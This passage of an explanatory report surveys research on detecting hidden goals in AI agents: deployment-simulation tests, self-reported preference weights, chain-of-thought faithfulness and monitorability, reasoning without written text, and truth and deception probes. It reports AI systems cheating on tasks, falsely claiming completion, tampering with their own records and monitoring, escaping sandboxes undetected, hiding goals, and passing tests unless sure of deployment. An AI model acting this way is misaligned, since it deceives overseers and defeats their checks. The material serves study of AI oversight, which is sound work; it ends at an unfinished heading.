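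Evaluators can also take their tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an OpenAI method that takes the openings of past user conversations, has a new model continue them, and checks the results for known kinds of misbehaviour. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The method also predicted how often misbehaviour would occur after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the method was more accurate than assuming that the previous rate would continue. The researchers could compare it with tests using deliberately challenging prompts in four of the 11 cases, and it was more accurate in all four.

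The main limitation, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the method covers only risks common enough to appear in current use. If an agent gets a chance to steal something valuable in one conversation out of 100,000, a replay of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a case. An evaluator can write a test for that situation, but an invented scenario is more likely to look like a test. A hidden goal would matter most in rare, high-stakes situations, which are also the hardest to test realistically.

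Realistic tests may also fail to catch a very cautious agent. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses an agent with a hidden goal that behaves well unless it is sure that it is in deployment. Even if it couldn't recognise tests, this agent would pass any test that left it in doubt, so the owner's 5% would not change.

Brazilek and Ornament propose making real work look more like a test, so that the agent is never sure whether it is being tested. This would reduce the mutual information between what the agent sees and which setting it is in, as a realistic test does. But it could backfire with an agent like Mythos 5, by giving it another reason to think that its targets are simulated.

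## Checking how an agent weighed its options

An agent can pass every test for reasons that would lead it astray elsewhere, so the owner of the vault may want to know how it weighed its options. Suppose the agent has to buy a new lock and rates two of them out of 10, where a higher cost score means a cheaper lock:

| | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lock A | 8 | 3 |
| Lock B | 4 | 8 |

If cost has weight *w*, quality has weight 1 − *w*, and the agent buys the lock with the higher total, it buys A when

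8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) > 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* > 5/9. Buying A therefore shows only that cost has more than about 56% of the weight. An agent that gives cost 57% and one that ignores quality completely would both buy it.

Observing more choices narrows the range for *w*. A lock C that scores 6 on cost and 2 on quality beats B only if *w* is above 3/4, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must have a weight between 5/9 and 3/4. If each further comparison halves the range, another five will bring its width below 0.01.

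This works only if the weights stay the same from one choice to the next. If the agent pays more attention to cost whenever a request mentions a budget, a single weight may not explain all its choices. The observer also has to know everything the agent takes into account. If the agent adds 2 points to lock A because it favours the manufacturer, A wins whenever *w* is above 1/3, so an agent that cares more about quality than cost can still buy the cheap lock. An observer who didn't know about the extra points would conclude that the agent was thrifty.

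Even weights that predict every choice may not describe how the agent decided. An agent with *w* = 0.6 prefers A to B and B to C, but so does an agent that adds nothing up and takes the cheapest lock with a quality of at least 3. The observer therefore needs evidence of how the agent decided, and the easiest way to get some is to ask it.

### Asking the agent for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models can report how much weight they give each attribute when making a choice. To know the right answers, the researchers set the weights themselves. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. They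 then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights, and the models couldn't guess them from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers next had each model make 50 new choices for every character and calculated which weights best predicted those choices. In separate conversations, they told the model to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Because the model never chose and reported in the same conversation, it could not work out the weights from its earlier choices.

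A second round of fine-tuning gave the models practice at reporting by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. The researchers then tested them on the other half, and on characters that had never appeared in the training on choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas about what the character would like. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

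| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the training choices and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and reports by the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the model used and its own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used for new characters and reports, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
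| Weights used for new characters and reports, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last two rows matter most for checking real agents, whose preferences nobody has installed on purpose. Practice on artificial preferences made the models better at reporting preferences they already had. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even after practice the figure is only 55%. An owner who suspects the agent of favouring one manufacturer needs the reported weight for manufacturer to be right, and good average accuracy across 500 attributes doesn't guarantee that.

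Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examined their own workings to describe the weights, since training on the choices may have taught them to give these descriptions as a side effect. The researchers tested only this kind of decision, with attributes that a model can add up, so the skill may not extend to other processes.

The researchers could grade such reports only because the models' choices already revealed the weights. An owner most needs a report when the agent's choices don't reveal its weights, but then nobody can grade the report. The models also had no reason to hide anything, whereas an agent with a secret favourite would. Such reports are therefore more useful as leads than as checks. If the agent says it gives some weight to the manufacturer, the owner can swap the labels on the locks and see whether its choice changes.

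An agent can also describe its action accurately but give a doubtful account of whether it was acceptable. When AISI asked models about tasks they had cheated on, those that acknowledged what they had done often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Does the written reasoning match the choice?

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, so the owner can read reasoning that was recorded before anyone questioned the agent. This reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

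One approach is to change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, put mistakes into intermediate steps, or paraphrased it. Suppose a model writes that a train left at three and took two hours, so it arrived at five. If a researcher changes "two" to "four" and the model still answers "five", it probably wasn't calculating from the written step. But it might also have noticed the mistake and corrected it silently, so an unchanged answer isn't conclusive.

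The other approach is to change the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, with reasoning.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

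*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports tests of this kind. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning about 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for C with no mention of the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to look at option C more closely, find a real argument for it, and answer on that basis. The written steps would then be the ones that led to the answer, though they would leave out why the model took them. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for the word "professor" can mislead whether or not the word appears.

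An unmentioned hint is, however, a serious omission for judging how an agent weighed its options, even if every written step is genuine. If the agent looks for arguments in favour of a lock because it likes the manufacturer, the arguments may all be sound, but its liking for the manufacturer will still have decided the purchase.

### When reading the reasoning is enough

A less ambitious aim is to catch bad behaviour, even if the text doesn't explain everything behind it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the leading AI companies, argues for this aim. It gives two reasons why a model's intentions might show up in its reasoning.

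The first is necessity. Most language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use a late layer's result only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text, so a plan that requires such a chain will leave traces there.

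The second is propensity, the tendency of models to think out loud even when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Propensity is the weaker support, since training or a change in circumstances could remove it.

Korbak and colleagues are careful about what necessity establishes. Some of the reasoning for a hard task must be in the text, but it could be the harmless part, with the incriminating part left out. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning. And the advantage may not last, for several reasons:

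- Reinforcement learning that rewards only results gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.
- Rewarding reasoning for looking good may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.
- Training the final answers to please people may affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let models reason at length in activations without writing anything.

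They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, proposed a way of measuring it. A second model, the monitor, tries to predict some property of the agent's behaviour, and its score is

(share of positive cases it flags) × (share of negative cases it leaves alone).

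A monitor that flags every run catches all of the misbehaviour but clears none of the harmless runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of runs with the behaviour and 99% of runs without it scores 0.98 whether the behaviour occurs in half of all runs or in 1%. Its F1 score, a widely used alternative, would fall from 0.99 to about 0.66, because at 1% half of its alarms would be false.

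Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. In *outcome-property* tests, the agent's behaviour shows what it did. If a programming task is impossible and the agent's program still passes the checks, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell. In *process* tests, a problem has only a few known solutions. For example, one physics question about a fast-moving particle has three solutions, each relying on different theorems. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which one from the agent's reasoning.

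*Intervention* tests come closest to measuring how an agent weighs a consideration. The researchers add something to the input, see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and check whether the monitor can find the reason. Some of these tests are more realistic than adding a hint from a professor. In one, the agent diagnoses a patient with or without being told the patient's own opinion. In another, it gives advice with or without a stored note of the user's gender, and the monitor is tested on whether it can detect any resulting bias.

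These tests face a difficulty that affects any claim about why an agent chose something. Suppose an agent without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks C 25% of the time. With a hint pointing to C, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks C in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. Nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint was responsible. If the hint only ever makes C more likely, the researchers can be sure that it was responsible for at least

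(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of the answers "C". The true figure here is 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%, but the two rates alone can't show that. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full marks for this part if it flags at least 71%. The gap disappears when the agent never picks C without the hint, so they advise researchers to use questions on which the behaviour is rare to begin with.

Tests of models including GPT-5 Thinking, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found most of them fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Running a smaller model for longer could therefore match the ability of a larger one and make it easier to monitor, but would use more computing power overall. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the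 agent's reasoning about them also helped.

The clearest failures came in tasks where the tools did not work and the agent pretended to have finished. Such a lie takes no planning, so the agent's reasoning often didn't mention it, which fits the argument from necessity. Favouring one manufacturer takes no planning either, so the reasoning may also not show how the agent weighed its options.

### A reason that the model dismissed

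A monitor can detect a consideration in an agent's text without revealing how much weight the agent gave it. For example, a model in training may believe that one answer is right but that its trainers expect another. It may write that giving the expected answer would prevent training from removing its honesty, dismiss this thought, and then give the expected answer anyway.

The model dismissed the reason in its written reasoning but still made the choice that the reason recommended. Several explanations fit. The reason may have influenced the choice anyway. The model may have wanted the reward for giving the expected answer, which would have been enough to produce the choice without any concern for its future honesty. Or it may have lost confidence in its own answer.

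We would learn more by removing the reason and rerunning the task. For instance, we could convince the model that its answer would not affect its training. Suppose it gave the expected answer in 60% of runs with the reason and 45% without it. By the calculation that Guan and colleagues use, the reason would account for at least (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 25% of the expected answers in the runs that included it, regardless of what the model wrote about it. Removing only that reason is difficult, because a model that expects no training may also give less weight to the reward.

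### Solving hard problems without writing

Guan and colleagues were not particularly alarmed by the trends they measured. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was also reassuring. It reported that models mostly failed when told to control what appeared in their reasoning. The evidence became less reassuring later that year with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

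凤凰网科技 reports that AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without written working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the model spends on them.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by another group, gives a similar but less certain figure. It puts the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a sensible curve. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On tasks with short answers, this lowered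 the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. Astra's ability also varied widely across the benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate, from 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task.

In one side experiment, they added meaningless counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the prompt before Astra answered. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the network more places to compute. Someone who read every word of the conversation would have learned nothing about this extra computation.

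These results weaken the argument from necessity but do not refute it. An agent planning a theft that would take a person all day to work out may still have to reason in text. But a person can choose between two locks, or decide to favour a manufacturer, in a few seconds. An agent like Astra could weigh such considerations entirely in its activations, and if it wrote any reasoning about them, it would do so only from propensity, not because it needed to.

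OpenAI states in the system card for Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also looks for signs of misalignment in all external use of Astra that involves tools, both to learn more about the model's behavior and to add a layer of protection. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues identified two likely causes of reduced monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Better text prediction and some changes in architecture let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call their measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not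 materially reduce monitorability. The two findings are compatible because a model may become able to control its written reasoning before it has any motive to do so.

Without readable reasoning, monitors have to rely on actions, and AISI's tests give some idea of how much they can miss. In a simulation, models tried to escape a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without being detected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

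Written reasoning is still useful. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that agents running on Astra had tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and that their reasoning showed this openly. AISI also found that models have trouble keeping a specified subject out of their reasoning when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. But OpenAI's tests showed that agents write noticeably less once they know they are being monitored, so a short or empty reasoning record is poor evidence that an agent had nothing to consider.

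### Plans inside the network

Researchers can also look for the weighing itself in the computations that lead to a choice. They have had the most success with planning, because they can check a plan's content against what the agent does next.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network behind the chess program Leela. The network can choose good moves without the program's usual search through possible continuations. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, in positions selected because the network handled them well. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information, so the researchers also replaced the activations for a single square with those from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where a piece would land two turns later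 disrupted the choice of the current move far more than doing it to most other squares.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes decoded which way the agent expected to push a box from each square. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent often followed it.

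Language models also plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared in its network, and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

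Interventions like these give better evidence about a choice than anything the agent writes, because they change a suspected cause and leave the rest of the situation alone. They also don't rely on the agent's cooperation. In these experiments, though, they show what the agent was planning but give little evidence of why it preferred that plan. If the network represents the covered lens two steps ahead, the agent might be heading for it or avoiding it. To measure how the agent weighs cost against quality, a researcher would have to find where the network represents each, vary each by a known amount, and see how large a change in one offsets a change in the other. Even then, more than one account of the mechanism may fit the results.

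### Is there a goal to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better instruments would help. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement depends on how the observer chooses to describe the agent and its goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering looks the same as the best possible search. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero to any goal the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest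 score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.

A second method, by Everitt and colleagues (2025), deals with some of these cases by measuring ability first. The researchers estimate an agent's abilities under controlled conditions, work out the best result those abilities allow, and compare it with what the agent achieves. If a robot can carry eight boxes an hour and carries four, it is using half of its ability on the task, however many another robot could carry. This helps separate unwillingness from inability, but somebody still has to specify the task.

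Specifying the agent's goal is the harder problem. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a wide margin. One can always add another condition to a goal, and behaviour that fits the shorter description will often fit the longer one. Other agents make this harder. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the second mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second may be reasoning about the first. Calculating what each should do quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

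In their view, looking inside the agent does not settle the question, for two reasons. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. An astronaut traveling to the Evening Star is traveling to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same.

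To support the first of these points, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance when there were enough networks to give a reliable result. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the networks.

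The experiment gives good reason only to distrust probes that are moved from one network to another without adjustment. The probes received the raw weights, and separately trained networks can arrange the same computation in very different ways. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned. The experiment has little bearing on the chess and Sokoban studies, which decoded plans from the activations of a single network and checked them by intervention. It is also doubtful that sorting points into two groups counts as a goal.

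The argument about descriptions is stronger, and it limits what an owner can ask. The question "What does this agent want?" may have no single answer, just as the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line could be a success or a failure depending on what its designers intended. The owner can still ask whether the agent would buy lock A from another manufacturer, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's theory of goals. The owner can choose the questions that matter for the diamond, but a consideration nobody has thought of, such as the manufacturer's name, goes unmeasured until it changes a choice that somebody notices.

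Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users state the assumptions behind them. They would prefer to put agents together in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without attributing mental states to them. They acknowledge that people will use agents in ways that today's simulations don't anticipate, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

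## Reading beliefs and deceptive intent from internal states

An owner can measure an agent's activations while it does its real work, without a simulation. If the agent is hiding the theft of the diamond, some of those activations should represent that the diamond is gone, whatever the agent writes. Researchers have built probes to detect such beliefs, and others to detect the intention to deceive.

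### How to train a probe

Training a truth probe takes four steps. The example statements below appear in Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, and "Rome is the name of a country" is false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and copy the activations of one layer at the last word. Information in these models flows only forward, so the activations at earlier words cannot reflect the whole statement.
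3. Adjust a set of weights until they turn the activations into a score near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
4. Choose a threshold above which the probe's answer counts as "true".

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training gave the probe weights of 1 and −2. A statement with activations (3, 1) would score σ(3 − 2) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One with activations (1, 2) would score σ(1 − 4) = σ(−3) ≈ 0.05. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have thousands of activations.

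The weak point of a truth probe is its training labels. Trainers can use only statements they can label with confidence, and among such statements many other properties coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". If a few labels repeat popular mistakes, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

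This brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In every case the vault's owner can label, a person watching the camera would also be right, so a probe could learn to detect whether the diamond is there or whether a person would think it is. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but a model that has learned to predict human writing probably already represents what people believe, and the probe only has to find that representation.

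Even a probe that is always right might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of each tip, so the forecasts come entirely from the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern of activations counts as a belief only if the model also uses the pattern to do its tasks and the pattern can be wrong.

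Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments showed how easily a probe can learn to detect something other than truth. They trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model, using statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested them on scientific facts. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81–83% of the facts correctly, but only 37–41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Scores that far below 50% suggest that the probes largely ignored the "not". Further training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 53–60%. They expect more training on negations to help, but it would rule out only one of the properties that coincide with truth.

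### Finding truth without labels

If labels are the problem, one option is a method that doesn't use them, such as contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers build two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

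[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that outputs 0.9 twice has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations separately for "yes" texts and "no" texts, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the final word.

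On ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also did well when a model was writing falsehoods. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after), so the right answers were apparently still available inside the model.

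However, swapping "true" and "false" throughout the formula leaves the loss unchanged, so the method separates answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, and outlined a way to identify the true group without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that the formula fits any yes-or-no property of the questions as well as it fits truth. For example, a probe could answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question begins with a vowel, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible.

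The proof establishes only that such probes exist. Training might still favour the probe that tracks truth, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probe it finds. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many training runs the probe perfectly predicted which word they had added.

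They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. When the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies. This failure matters most for the vault, because a probe that has learned Alice's opinion is doing what the human simulator does.

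Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with sentences and their negations. At one layer, their probe scored sentences without a negation 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly, but only 57% of its answers were correct. Subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this, but it did not. More complex consistency rules would exclude some false candidates, but "most people believe this" is nearly as consistent as "this is true".

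### From truth to deceptive intent

A probe for deception should flag an agent that lies but not one that makes an honest mistake, even if both write the same false sentence. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained what became the standard probe of this kind.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's design. The researchers give a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They train the probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement. They discard the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement. This cuts a statement off at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to rely on the effect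 of the instruction rather than the truth of the statement.

The probe was trained on short, simple data, but it did well on much more complicated tests, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probe separated deceptive from honest responses by Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction that needed only the model's 22nd layer.

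An owner also needs to know how much deception the probe catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the correct threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

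The probe also responds to some scenarios that are only about deception, such as fiction. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same design to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of the honesty benchmark MASK, which is worse than guessing. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative gave 0.721, and the best choice for each dataset gave 0.797.

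Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. But they picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results. An organisation that doesn't know how its agent might deceive can't choose instructions this way, and a probe for the wrong kind of deception may give false reassurance.

### What else a deception probe may detect

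*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark that covers a wider range of lies. Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. They failed most often where a reader couldn't recognise the lie from the transcript alone, which is where an owner would most need a probe.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reasons. They told models to play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested whether probes would flag the false answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This is debatable, since an actor isn't lying, but a user who believes the flat-earther ends up equally misinformed.

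Most probes seemed to work until the researchers put the true answers after the flat-earther's instructions as well, so that the probes could no longer succeed by recognising the instructions. In another test, the model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with an incorrect answer in square brackets, "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which measures how reliably they ranked true answers above false ones.

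| What the probe was trained on | Lies in character, truth as assistant | Both in character | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including some where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

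The last column suggests that the first four probes had largely learned to detect disobedience. Models normally learn that lying breaks the rules, so lying and disobedience go together in most training data. An agent that lies on orders would be classified as honest by such a probe.

The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They chose its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the final column is expected. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the probe had not trained on characters of this kind. But a probe designed to avoid known confusions can still have unknown ones. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confusions, but only 0.171 when both answers were in character.

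A truth probe may also miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably mislead people without writing anything false. For example, an agent that has switched off the alarm could mislead people by truthfully reporting that no alarm went off all night.

### The best results so far

By 2026, researchers could test probes on larger models and on lies that were harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One assumed that its user was a woman and translated "I went to the bakery" into French with a feminine ending, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

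The standard deception probe had an AUROC of 0.91 when ordinary versions of these models lied on instruction, and 0.75 on the models trained to lie. At its chosen threshold, it was barely better than guessing. A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because to prove that a test case is a lie, someone must already have detected it by another method. The test therefore excludes lies that no existing method can detect.

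A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more data and larger probes. They gathered 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In most cases that reason was in the transcript itself, such as a tool result that contradicted the statement. Their largest probes read six layers and many tokens at once, whereas the standard probe reads one layer.

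They then monitored agents that had been told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On two benchmarks of such sabotage, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, while the best monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976 and cost much more to run. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor built on Kimi K3. More training data kept improving the results, up to the full dataset.

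The most important test for the ELK problem used pairs of models that gave identical denials of a hidden goal. Only one model in each pair had the goal, so no reader could tell from the words which was lying. For five of eight models with hidden goals, the probes separated true denials from false ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. This is the best evidence so far that a probe trained on lies people can check also detects some lies they can't check.

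This evidence is still weaker than the owner of the vault would want. Hollinsworth and colleagues knew the right answers because they knew how each model had been trained, and they kept only lies that a monitor had spotted in the model's reasoning. The probes also did no better on average than a much simpler method, which measured how strongly the model favoured "No" when asked whether it had answered truthfully. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probes and 0.913 for the simpler method. A model that had learned to hide its preference for "No" might defeat the simpler method, but nobody had trained these models to evade either method.

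One model steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with users on the free plan. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms. When a free user asked, it caught only 2% of them, no more than chance. The researchers suggest that the model's free-plan persona may in some sense believe it has no such goal. An auditor who questions an agent while its goal is dormant could therefore get an honest denial and a clean reading from the probe.

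### Why most alarms would be false

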